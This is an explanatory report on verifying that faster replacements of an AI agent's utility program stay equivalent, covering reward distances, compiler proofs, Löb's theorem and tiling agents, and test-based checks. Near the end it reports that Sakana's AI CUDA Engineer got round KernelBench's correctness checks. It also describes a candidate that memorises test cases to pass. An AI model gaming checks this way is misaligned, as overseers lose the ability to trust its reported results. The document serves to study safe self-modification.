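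C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capitals S, A and S′ stand for states and actions that the checker draws at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula compares the reward for a transition with the average rewards for leaving s and s′. Any potential added to the rewards also appears in these averages and cancels out.

The checker then draws transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the standardized rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the distance.

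Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from using the best policy for the replacement, instead of the best policy for the original, is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the original rewards. K is large if the two best policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The limit falls to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. If the coverage distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of possible transitions. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K can reach 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096, which makes the number multiplying ‖R‖₂ · D about 1.3 million.

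Skalse and colleagues found other weaknesses in EPIC while developing an alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). EPIC can give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. Its limit on regret also depends on the size of the rewards, but the loss matters more as a share of what the agent could have gained. If the best and worst policies differ in value by 0.02, a loss of 0.02 is the worst possible, however large the individual rewards are.

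STARC is a family of distances between reward functions. Each one puts both functions into a standard form, divides each by a measure of its size, and then measures how far apart they are. The standard form removes the effects of potential-based shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps the action's average reward the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way.

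For any given environment and STARC distance, the largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case. To turn a distance into a limit on regret, a checker has to know the larger constant. The 2ε rule has no unknown constant, but it requires the checker to bound every discrepancy.

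Skalse and colleagues tested many distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measures of size and difference. Another STARC distance reached 0.873. These results favour STARC, but Skalse and colleagues calculated regret only from optimal policies.

Equivalence is harder to check in large environments, because the checker has to estimate distances from samples. In a simulated task called Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90, probably because the calculation sums absolute values, so all noise adds to the estimate. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward function was about 1.71. The method put the functions in the expected order, which is enough for choosing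 among them, but a checker that accepted only distances near zero would have rejected an equivalent function.

Computing EPIC exactly requires the reward for every transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as feasible only in small environments. If the original utility computation takes one second per transition, scoring all 4,096 transitions in the example above would take a little over an hour. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are 4 million transitions, which would take 46 days.

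### Inputs that seem unreachable

A faster program may differ from the original only on inputs that the agent should never encounter. If those inputs are truly unreachable, the difference can't affect any choice, and checking them is wasted effort. STARC ignores such differences for this reason. But the designers may be wrong about which inputs are unreachable, as with the railway program that lost its code for ferry connections.

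A faster utility computation allows a larger search. A list of the days that came up in the slow search may leave out many that a search a thousand times larger will reach, so the checker should consider every input the faster search could give the program.

Small changes in the environment can matter too, even if the agent meets no new states. Suppose the agent can send a connecting train, which is equally likely to arrive on time or late. The original program gives a reward of 0.8 if the train is on time and 0.4 if it is late, and the replacement gives 1.0 and 0.2. Both programs therefore give sending the train an average reward of 0.6. If engineering work raises the chance of a late arrival to 90 per cent, the averages become 0.44 and 0.28. With an alternative worth 0.35, the agent should still send the train, but the replacement leads it to choose the alternative.

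Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues proved a much stronger version of this. If the outcome probabilities of some actions change even slightly, then for any choice of average rewards for those actions, there is a reward function that gives those averages in the new environment but was equivalent to the original in the old one. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to.

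EPIC compares rewards even on transitions that are impossible in the present environment, in case they later become possible. This is more cautious, but it may lead a checker to reject a fast program over differences that never matter. Gleave and colleagues note that leaving out impossible or unlikely transitions gives a tighter limit on regret. The designers can avoid some of this trade-off by adding a guard to the replacement. The railway program could check whether a day includes ferry traffic, and run the original if it does. That day would take a second to score, but the score would be right. The guard works only if it recognizes every case that the faster code can't handle.

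### Approximate equality is not transitive

Suppose the original scores a day at 0.700, its replacement at 0.715, and a third program at 0.730. With a tolerance of 0.02, the replacement matches both the original and the third program, but those two don't match each other because their scores differ by 0.030.

A series of replacements can't drift out of equivalence if equivalence means exact equality, equality up to scale and a constant, or identical rankings, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Gleave and colleagues prove that this also holds for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. A checker that uses one of these relations can compare a new program with any earlier one that has passed. If the checker allows a tolerance instead, the result depends on which program it uses as the reference.

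The error is still limited. If two comparisons each allow 0.02, the first and last programs differ by at most 0.04 on any outcome, though longer chains can drift further. Gleave and colleagues use this property, the triangle inequality, to save time when the original is slow. They suggest building a faster stand-in once, with a known maximum distance from the original, and comparing every candidate with it. The railway's designers could do the same with a tolerance. If they proved that the stand-in was always within 0.005 of the original, they could accept any candidate within 0.015 of the stand-in and keep the total within 0.02. The error limit would not grow with successive replacements, because every candidate would be compared with the same stand-in.

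### Same numbers, different running behaviour

All these relations compare the numbers that programs return and leave out how the programs run. A replacement is supposed to run faster, so an equivalence check can't require the same timing. But differences in timing, memory use or failures can change the agent's choices even when every number is correct.

Suppose a replacement scores most days in a millisecond but takes ten seconds on days with serious disruption. The railway machine abandons any day that takes longer than five seconds and averages the rest. One timetable scores 0.9 on 800 ordinary days and 0.2 on 64 disrupted ones. The original program takes one second per day, so the machine scores every day and gets the true average of about 0.85. With the replacement, it drops the disrupted days and gets 0.9. Every score the replacement returns is correct, but the timetable's average is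 off by about 0.05, which would exceed a tolerance of 0.02.

Memory use can cause a similar problem. A common way to speed up a program is to store earlier results, which takes up memory that the traffic simulator may need. If the simulator then uses a coarser model of the railway, the utility program will still score the simulation correctly, but the simulation will be less accurate.

The utility program may also crash on some inputs. The machine might then skip the day, give it 0, or keep the previous day's score by mistake. These responses can lead to different choices, so two programs that agree whenever both return a number may still not be interchangeable. If the original crashes on some days, it gives no score for the replacement to match, so the designers have to go back to the specification to decide what the replacement should return.

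The designers can deal with much of this by defining equivalence to include more than the numbers. They could require the replacement, for every input, either to return an acceptable number within a stated limit on time and memory or to clearly signal failure. They would also have to specify what the search does after a failure, for example running the original on that day. HSEARCH already includes part of this requirement, the proven time limit.

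## Proof of equivalence, and trust in the program that checks the proof

When there are too many outcomes to score one by one, only a proof can show that two programs agree on all of them. The proof starts from stated assumptions about how the programs run and concludes that their outputs are always equal, or always within the tolerance. Programmers already use such proofs in compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions and often replace slow code with faster code.

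### Why no method works for every pair of programs

No checker can take any two programs and always answer correctly whether they compute the same function. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, discards the result and returns 0. This second program is equivalent to one that simply returns 0 exactly when P eventually stops, so a perfect equivalence checker could determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

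Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is more general. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same function as the railway's original utility program is one such property, so equivalence is undecidable even when the original is fixed in advance and only the candidate varies.

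The theorem allows a checker that proves many pairs equivalent and leaves others undecided. Such a checker can stop after a time limit and reject any pair it hasn't proved equivalent, which makes it sound but incomplete, as Moser and colleagues use those terms.

Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. If the inputs are finite and each run has a time limit, a checker could in principle run both programs on every input. But if 100 yes-or-no facts describe a day of traffic, there are 2^100 possible days, and scoring them at one second each would take about 4 × 10^22 years.

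### A loop and a formula

Suppose passengers reach a platform one a minute, and the train leaves one minute after the last of them arrives. With n passengers, the waiting times are 1, 2, 3, ..., n minutes. The original program finds the total with a loop that starts from 0 and adds each number from 1 to n in order. The replacement calculates n(n + 1)/2, which takes three operations however many passengers there are.

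The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Here the invariant is that the total equals i(i + 1)/2 after i rounds.

1. Before the first round, i is 0 and the total is 0, which equals 0 × 1/2.
2. If the statement is true after i rounds, the next round adds i + 1. The total becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same statement for i + 1 rounds.
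3. The loop stops after n rounds, so its total is n(n + 1)/2.

Three short steps cover every possible n, but they apply to numbers of unlimited size, whereas computers store most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit counter goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from 0. With 65,536 passengers, the loop gives the right total of 2,147,516,416. The formula first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537. The product is too large for 32 bits, so it wraps round to 65,536, and the program returns half of that, 32,768.

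The two programs agree up to 65,535 passengers, so tests on ordinary trains would never reveal the fault. A proof that used the real rules of 32-bit arithmetic would fail, because the multiplication can overflow. The programmer could then repair the formula by first halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even, and multiplying the result by the other.

Fractions cause a different problem because computers round them. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A lot of faster code gets its speed by regrouping sums, so its results may not match the original's to the last digit. The proof must then show that the difference never exceeds ε, which usually means working out how much rounding error each operation can add.

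### Checking each output of an optimizer

Optimizers make thousands of such changes, and a proof that an optimizer is correct has to cover every program it might receive. Programmers would also have to redo parts of the proof whenever they changed the optimizer. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each of the optimizer's outputs against the corresponding input instead of proving the optimizer correct.

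The validator translates the original and optimized code into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for an input on which the optimized code does something the original does not allow. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the optimized code is safe to use. If it finds one, the programmer has an example of the error. If it runs out of time, the compiler can keep the original code.

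This works well for replacing a utility program, because the source of the faster code can be unreliable as long as the validator is sound. A person, a search through random edits or a language model could write the code. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), Jubi Taneja and colleagues had a language model rewrite loops so that the processor could handle several numbers at once, then checked the results with the validator Alive2. Alive2 could confirm fewer than half of the rewritten loops, so an agent that required proof would have given up much of the available speed.

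Nuno Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. They ran it on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM's developers had written to check the optimizations, and found dozens of new errors. They also found places where the manual for LLVM's intermediate language, the form in which it optimizes programs, was unclear or wrong about what some code should do. The developers had to agree on what the original code meant before anyone could say whether an optimization was correct. A checker for utility programs would face the same difficulty if the original program's language had unclear rules.

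Alive2 also misses some errors because it follows loops for only a limited number of rounds. If it followed the passenger loop for eight rounds, it would never reach the overflow at 65,536. A bounded check is a proof only for short loops, so a checker that accepted it as a proof for all inputs would be unsound.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues took the harder approach with CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. They wrote a computer-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source code requires. Xuejun Yang and colleagues later tested CompCert and many other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

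Csmith found errors in every compiler it tested. Most had many errors in their optimizing stages, but CompCert's optimizing stages had machine-checked proofs, and years of computing time revealed no case where they produced wrong code. Some of CompCert's errors were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover at the time. In another, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the space available. The proof allowed this because the mathematical description of the processor left out the size limit.

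This is strong evidence that proof works where it applies. It also suggests looking for remaining errors in the unverified code around the proof and in the description of the machine.

### Hutter's search for proven programs

Compilers improve a program using known techniques. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a method, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, that would find any faster program that can be proved equivalent to the original, including programs nobody has thought of. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), a problem is well defined in this sense if its solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that are quick to compute.

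The method starts with the original program p\* and an input x, and runs three processes side by side:

- Process A, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same result as p\* and never takes longer than a stated time limit t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- Process B, also with 10 per cent, calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input x and keeps track of the lowest.
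- Process C, with the remaining 80 per cent, runs the program with the lowest limit so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is now best.

When process C finishes, its answer is the one that p\* would have given, because it only ever runs p\* itself or programs with a proof of equivalence. Hutter shows that for any listed program p the whole search takes at most

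5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p, x) + c_p

Here time(t_p, x) is the time needed to calculate the time limit, and d_p and c_p depend on the program but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. The first allowance longer than t_p steps is at most twice t_p, and the allowances up to and including it total at most 4 · t_p. Since process C has only 80 per cent of the computing time, this takes at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p.

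Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. The search would match the faster method on large tables, to within the factor of 5 and the extra terms. Nobody knows whether a provable method that takes about n² log n steps exists, but if it did, the search would eventually match that too.

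The constants make this useless in practice. Hutter gives c_p as roughly 40 · 2^(l + 1) · l², where l is the length of the proof in bits, because process A may have to go through every shorter proof first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the constant is more than 10^300 steps. A computer that had done 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10^36. The other constant, d_p, is 40 · 2^(k), where k is the combined length of the program and its time limit, so it also grows exponentially. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous, and points out that people don't use the n^2.81 method either, because its constant makes it slower on tables of any practical size.

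Process A never reads the input, so the railway machine could keep its list of proven programs from one day to the next instead of repeating the proofs for each day's traffic. It would still have to wait for the first useful proof.

Hutter's method also accepts utility programs that guarantee a precision of ε within a known time, if the specification asks only for that precision. Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, because for each program there is another that is much faster on large inputs. Hutter's method is consistent with this result because it excludes programs without proofs and is optimal only among those with both a proof of correctness and a provable time limit.

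### The Gödel machine proves usefulness

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, the resources each computation uses, its initial program and its utility function. A search program builds proofs from these axioms. Each new line must be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own state or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the search can't add a claim that doesn't follow. The machine doesn't check whether a new program is equivalent to the old one.

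The machine waits for a proof that installing a particular new program at a particular time would give more expected utility than continuing to search. It then checks that this time hasn't already passed, and hands control to the new program. Continuing to search might turn up something better later, and the proof has to account for that, so Schmidhuber says the accepted change is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

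A Gödel machine's utility function accounts for the resources used in computing, unlike the one in Hibbard's model, so a faster program can be worth installing. If the machine could prove that a slightly inexact utility program would lead it to a plan worth 0.86 instead of 0.80, it would install that program, even though the program isn't equivalent to the old one. It would reject an exact replacement if it couldn't prove that the time saved was worth the time needed to install it.

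That proof may be easy, because the machine only has to show which expected utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close may be able to prove that it should leave now without working out the best route. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the proof search when making the change takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime. He also expects small changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites.

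In an alternative version, the machine accepts any change that it can prove is no worse. Both versions have to ignore changes that they can't prove are improvements or at least no worse, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named partly after Schmidhuber's, uses tests instead of proofs.

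Schmidhuber criticizes Hutter's search for wasting time on proofs about every input when only the current one matters. This is less wasteful for a utility program, because the railway machine will use the program on days it can't foresee, and a proof for all inputs remains valid when the search reaches unfamiliar timetables. A proof that the new program is useful needs many more assumptions about the world than a proof of equivalence, because it depends on a forecast of what the machine will do with the program.

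### A small checker that stays the same

An agent that relies on proofs also relies on the program that checks them. If that program has a bug, it could accept an invalid proof, and the agent could then adopt a utility program with a different goal.

The program that checks the proof can be short. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one only requires confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Hutter estimates that this takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the proof's length. For a proof of a million symbols, that is around 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Even a slow checker adds little to the machine's total computing time, because it runs once for each replacement, while the utility program may run millions of times a day.

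This answers much of Schmidhuber's objection to fixed components. The machine can rewrite its proof searcher repeatedly without changing the checker, because a bad searcher only produces proofs that the checker rejects. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which deals with agents that approve successors similar to themselves, also separates a component that suggests changes from one that verifies them.

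Keeping the checker fixed doesn't protect everything that gives the goal its meaning. In the forum discussion of the paper, a commenter imagined an AI whose thinking and decision algorithms could never change, with the goal written into the decision algorithm and only a store of beliefs open to revision. But the commenter noticed that the goal makes sense only together with certain beliefs. For example, the railway machine might keep the same utility program while its traffic simulator began to record a train's arrival when it passed the last signal. The program would then score the same journeys higher.

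If only the utility computation changes, a fixed checker is enough and self-reference causes no difficulties. Difficulties arise when the machine tries to replace the checker as well, perhaps with one that accepts larger steps so that proofs are shorter. The machine could also build another machine that does its own checking, which raises the same difficulties.

### Löb's theorem and the successor's proofs

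LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as one of trust. If an agent builds a successor, which builds another, the first agent needs a way to be sure that they all keep similar goals. The word "tiling" comes from floor tiles, which repeat the same pattern.

Suppose the present checker accepts proofs in a formal system T, a set of axioms with rules for drawing consequences. The machine is considering a successor that will also use T and will install a utility program whenever T proves that the program is safe. Before handing over, the machine tries to prove in T that whatever the successor proves will be true, which means proving "if T proves S, then S" for each statement S.

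Although the machine already relies on T, it can't meet this demand if T is consistent. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S", T can also prove S itself. If T could prove this implication for every S, it could therefore prove everything, including that unsafe programs are safe. A consistent T can prove the implication only for statements that it can prove anyway, and the machine can't identify those statements in advance, because the successor will consider programs that nobody has written yet.

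Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it L, and let it state "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. If T proves L, then it proves "if T proves L, then S", because that is what L states. It can also confirm that it has proved L, by checking the proof. So it proves S.
3. T can carry out step 2 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
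4. Combining this with step 1, T proves "if T proves L, then S". This is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 2, T proves S.

If S is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the claim "if T proves S, then S" is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The machine could use a stronger system to approve a successor that uses a weaker one. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, a machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But each successor must then use a weaker system than the last, so a machine that starts five levels above T runs out of levels after a few generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways to avoid it but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle.

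Real machines can examine only proofs of limited length, but this limit does not automatically remove the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

### Doubts about the tiling approach

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because a statistical test leaves some chance of disaster at every change, and a machine might make very many changes. He accepted that the paper was far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who can't do even that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess program.

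A commenter, Jonah, doubted that the work would be relevant. He expected the first general AI to have many interacting specialized modules, as he thought people do, and no mathematically defined utility function. He thought there were so many possible designs that research on any one was unlikely to help. He compared AI to bridge building, where engineers learned by experiment which materials were too weak and so ruled out whole classes of designs. He suggested that it might be better to wait until the design of advanced AI was clearer. Yudkowsky replied that ideas in computer science carry over from one program to another, so researchers can make progress without guessing the final design.

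Jonah's doubt applies more to some machines than to others. The railway machine has an explicit utility program, so it is clear what a faster version must be proved equivalent to. If a system's goal is spread across many modules, nobody can state the equivalence theorem until someone identifies which of the modules' computations make up the goal.

A graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI needs to prove its changes safe, or that it feasibly could. The student also thought the paper separated self-modification too sharply from learning, since any learning program changes itself all the time. Another participant agreed that an AI would rarely prove interesting statements in its normal thinking, but thought logic was still the natural place to begin because no other known language is as expressive.

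The student is right that learning leaves a gap in the proof method. A railway program that adjusts its estimates every night changes its behaviour each time. Writing a new proof every morning would be impractical. A proof could instead cover the adjustment procedure, by showing that the resulting scores stay within the tolerance whatever data arrive. This is possible for some simple procedures but much harder for large learned models.

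### Replacing a checker without claiming that it is right

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa shows that a machine can replace its proof checker without first solving the Löbian obstacle. Milawa starts with a small checker that accepts only very simple steps, so proofs of anything interesting are extremely long. Davis then wrote a series of checkers that accept larger and larger steps, and used earlier checkers to verify later ones.

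For each new checker, Milawa requires a proof that every statement the checker accepts as proved can also be proved under the original rules, perhaps with a far longer proof. This requirement concerns what the two programs accept, not whether the accepted statements are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. A person who trusts the original rules can therefore trust the latest checker, but their trust in the original rules has to come from somewhere other than Milawa.

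This is close to what a careful replacement of a utility program requires. The later version has to match a fixed original, and the machine doesn't have to prove that the original was right. If every checker accepts only what the original rules can prove, the standard doesn't loosen from one checker to the next. A later checker might reject some proofs that an earlier one accepted, but the machine would only miss some replacements as a result.

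Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified Milawa's small core with a separate prover, HOL4. They proved, down to the machine code, that the core prints only true theorems when it runs on a verified version of the programming language Lisp. The evidence for Milawa therefore no longer depends only on Milawa's own proofs, but it does depend on HOL4 and on the description of the processor.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar addressed the stronger demand in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They gave HOL4 a way to infer a statement from a proof that it is provable. This required assuming that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove its existence. The assumption makes the system strong enough to approve proofs in the ordinary version of its logic. They also showed how an endless series of such assumptions could support systems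 that replace themselves repeatedly. The method has a working implementation, but its users have to accept much stronger assumptions than they need to check a railway program.

Milawa's approach is more useful for verified speed-ups. Fallenstein and Kumar's becomes relevant when an agent must judge for itself that its successor's conclusions are true, for example because it intends to act on them.

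### Agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that chooses by expected utility doesn't need certainty, so it may be able to trust a successor without a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and they sketch conditions under which an agent trusts its own later decisions.

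Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, with an action for everything it might observe. For every plan that includes self-modification, another leads to the same outward actions without it. If utility depends only on those actions, the plan without modification is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this kind of trust, called Vingean reflection, among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

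A second theorem covers an agent that chooses each action separately. It assumes that the agent's choices never work against one another. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent could have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption.

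The assumption that only outward actions matter is the larger obstacle for a utility program. In their example, a fair problem must not penalize an agent for running on a particular type of processor or being written in a particular language. Their model leaves running time out of the agent's actions, so it rates slow and fast utility programs equally if they lead to the same choices. The theorems can show that an agent has no reason to change its goal, but not that it has a reason to make its utility program faster.

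Probabilities also make it harder to rely on a separate checker. In logic, a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, but a probability can fall when new evidence arrives. A component that suggests changes could therefore present only the evidence in their favour, and the checker would have to look for evidence it hadn't been shown. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason the split between suggesting and verifying doesn't carry over to agents that maximize expected utility.

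### What a proof leaves out

Every proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. For instance, one of the Gödel machine's axioms is that a counter showing the next instruction goes up by 1 at each step unless the program jumps or the counter is full. If the designers leave out a condition, they can prove things that are false of the real machine, as the PowerPC error in CompCert shows.

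Schmidhuber suggests that, because hardware can fail, a realistic machine would treat theorems about its hardware as true only with some probability. The designers would then need to estimate that probability from experience with the hardware, since the proof can't supply it.

A theorem covers only the properties it states. If the designers want limits on time and memory as well as equal utility values, the proof has to include those limits, and each additional requirement makes the proof harder to find.

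A proof of equivalence also does not correct a wrong specification, such as the railway specification that ignores passengers left on the platform. Hutter notes that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

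## Tests in place of proof

Many faster utility programs will never be proved equivalent to the original. The solver may run out of time, or the new program may be a learned model too large to analyse. The checker can still run both programs on the same outcomes and compare their scores. If it picks those outcomes at random, it can use simple statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the programs disagree on the rest.

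### What a million agreements show

Suppose the railway's designers draw a million days of traffic at random, and on every one the replacement's score is within the tolerance of the original's. Let p be the share of all such days on which the programs differ by more than the tolerance. The chance that n random days all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A replacement that disagrees with the original on three in a million inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a million random tests without a disagreement. One with a higher disagreement rate would pass less often, so if a replacement passes, the designers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about three in a million. For any large number of tests n, the limit is about 3/n.

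That still allows about 259 disagreements (3 × 86.4) in a day's search of 86.4 million outcomes. To lower the limit to one a day, the designers would need about 259 million successful tests. At one second each, the original would take 3,000 days to score them.

The test limits how often the programs disagree, not by how much, so the damage from 259 disagreements depends on where they fall. The machine averages 864 days for each timetable, so one wrong day changes that average by at most 1/864, or about 0.001. If all 259 fell on the same timetable, its average could be wrong by 0.30. This is a realistic worry because one mistake in the code may affect every day with some unusual feature, and a timetable may produce that feature repeatedly.

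The limit also applies only to outcomes drawn in the same way as the tests. The machine searches for high-scoring outcomes, so it is more likely than a random sample to reach outcomes that the replacement overrates. Random tests can also miss rare kinds of day. If one day in a million has ferry traffic, a million tests have a 37 per cent chance of including no ferry. The designers can sample known rare cases separately. If they test 10,000 ferry days and find no disagreement, the disagreement rate on ferry days is probably below three in 10,000.

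The test days must also be new to whoever writes the candidate. A program that stored the original's scores for the million test days, and returned 0 for every other day, would pass and run fast. If the designers keep the test days secret, they can save the original's scores and reuse them. The original takes 11.6 days to score the million test days, but a later candidate that needs a millisecond for each can finish in about 17 minutes. The designers then have less reason to compare each candidate with the previous program instead of the original. However, each result reveals a little about the test days, and the more candidates they test, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck.

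### Random edits and bounded error

Programmers can often make numerical code faster by accepting less accurate answers. Compilers mostly don't do this, because the rules for rounding are complicated. The alternative is to search for faster code and measure its error afterwards.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a program that works this way on short stretches of processor instructions without loops. STOKE starts with code from an ordinary compiler, runs it on randomly generated inputs and records the results as test cases.

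STOKE then edits the instructions at random. It may replace an instruction, change the values it works on, or swap two instructions. STOKE gives each version a score that combines its errors on the test cases with an estimate of its running time, and lower scores are better. It always keeps an edit that lowers the score. If an edit raises the score by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a positive setting. Accepting some worse versions lets the search reach better code that no single edit would produce. At the end, STOKE takes the versions whose scores are within 20 per cent of the lowest, times them on the real machine and returns the fastest.

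A later version, in *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (2014), lets the user decide how much error to accept. It measures error in units in the last place, the number of steps between two results in the list of numbers the computer can represent. The search doesn't penalize errors below the user's limit, so it can accept them in exchange for speed. Near 0.7, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the railway's tolerance of 0.01 would allow an error of about 90 trillion units, and the search could discard most of the digits.

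STOKE produced less precise versions of functions in Intel's handwritten numerical library, and these versions ran up to six times faster than the originals. Using it on parts of two complete programs, a physical simulation and a ray tracer, made each over 30 per cent faster.

Formal verification methods of the time couldn't handle most of these changes, so STOKE ran a second random search, this time over inputs, to find the largest error. This search is guaranteed to find the largest error if it runs forever, but when it stops after an hour, the user knows only the largest error it has found. The paper therefore claims "strong evidence of correctness" rather than a proof.

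Searching for errors is a better test for a utility program than random sampling, because the planning machine will also be searching. It works well if the error grows gradually towards its worst value, since the search can follow the increase. It would probably miss a fault like the overflow at 65,536 passengers if the error were zero at all nearby values.

PROMISE, a tool described in *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions* (2026), makes more limited changes than STOKE. The user states how many digits of the result must be correct. PROMISE starts with high precision everywhere, lowers it in one part of the program after another, and discards any version that gives too few correct digits. It doesn't invent new methods, but a person can read the result and see which parts have lost precision.

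### Language models that write faster code

The closest current practice to replacing a utility program on the basis of tests is using language models to speed up the code that runs AI systems. Much of this work concerns kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets 250 such tasks. In each, the language model starts with a working program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and must write a faster one that gives the same output. The PyTorch program corresponds to the original utility program.

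KernelBench tests correctness by running both programs on five random inputs of a fixed size and type. Ouyang and colleagues think random tests suit kernels particularly well, because kernels have few branches and the main concern is whether the arithmetic is right.

Five tests are very few by the rule above. A program that failed on 45 per cent of inputs would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all five. But each test compares a whole table of numbers, with 65,536 entries in one of the tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. In that sample, every kernel that passed the first five tests passed all 100, and every kernel that returned wrong values failed on all 100.

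The numbers don't have to match exactly. KernelBench accepts an output x in place of the correct y if

|x − y| ≤ t + t · |y|

where t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. If the correct value is 1, a 16-bit result may be off by 0.02. Some developers consider this too loose. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels, tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to match the demands of production use.

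In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels for KernelBench's tasks. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, programmers outside the company found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found ways around the correctness checks, apologized and said it would revise the results. The search favored fast kernels and used the test as proof of correctness, so a kernel that exploited a fault in the test looked like a large speed-up.

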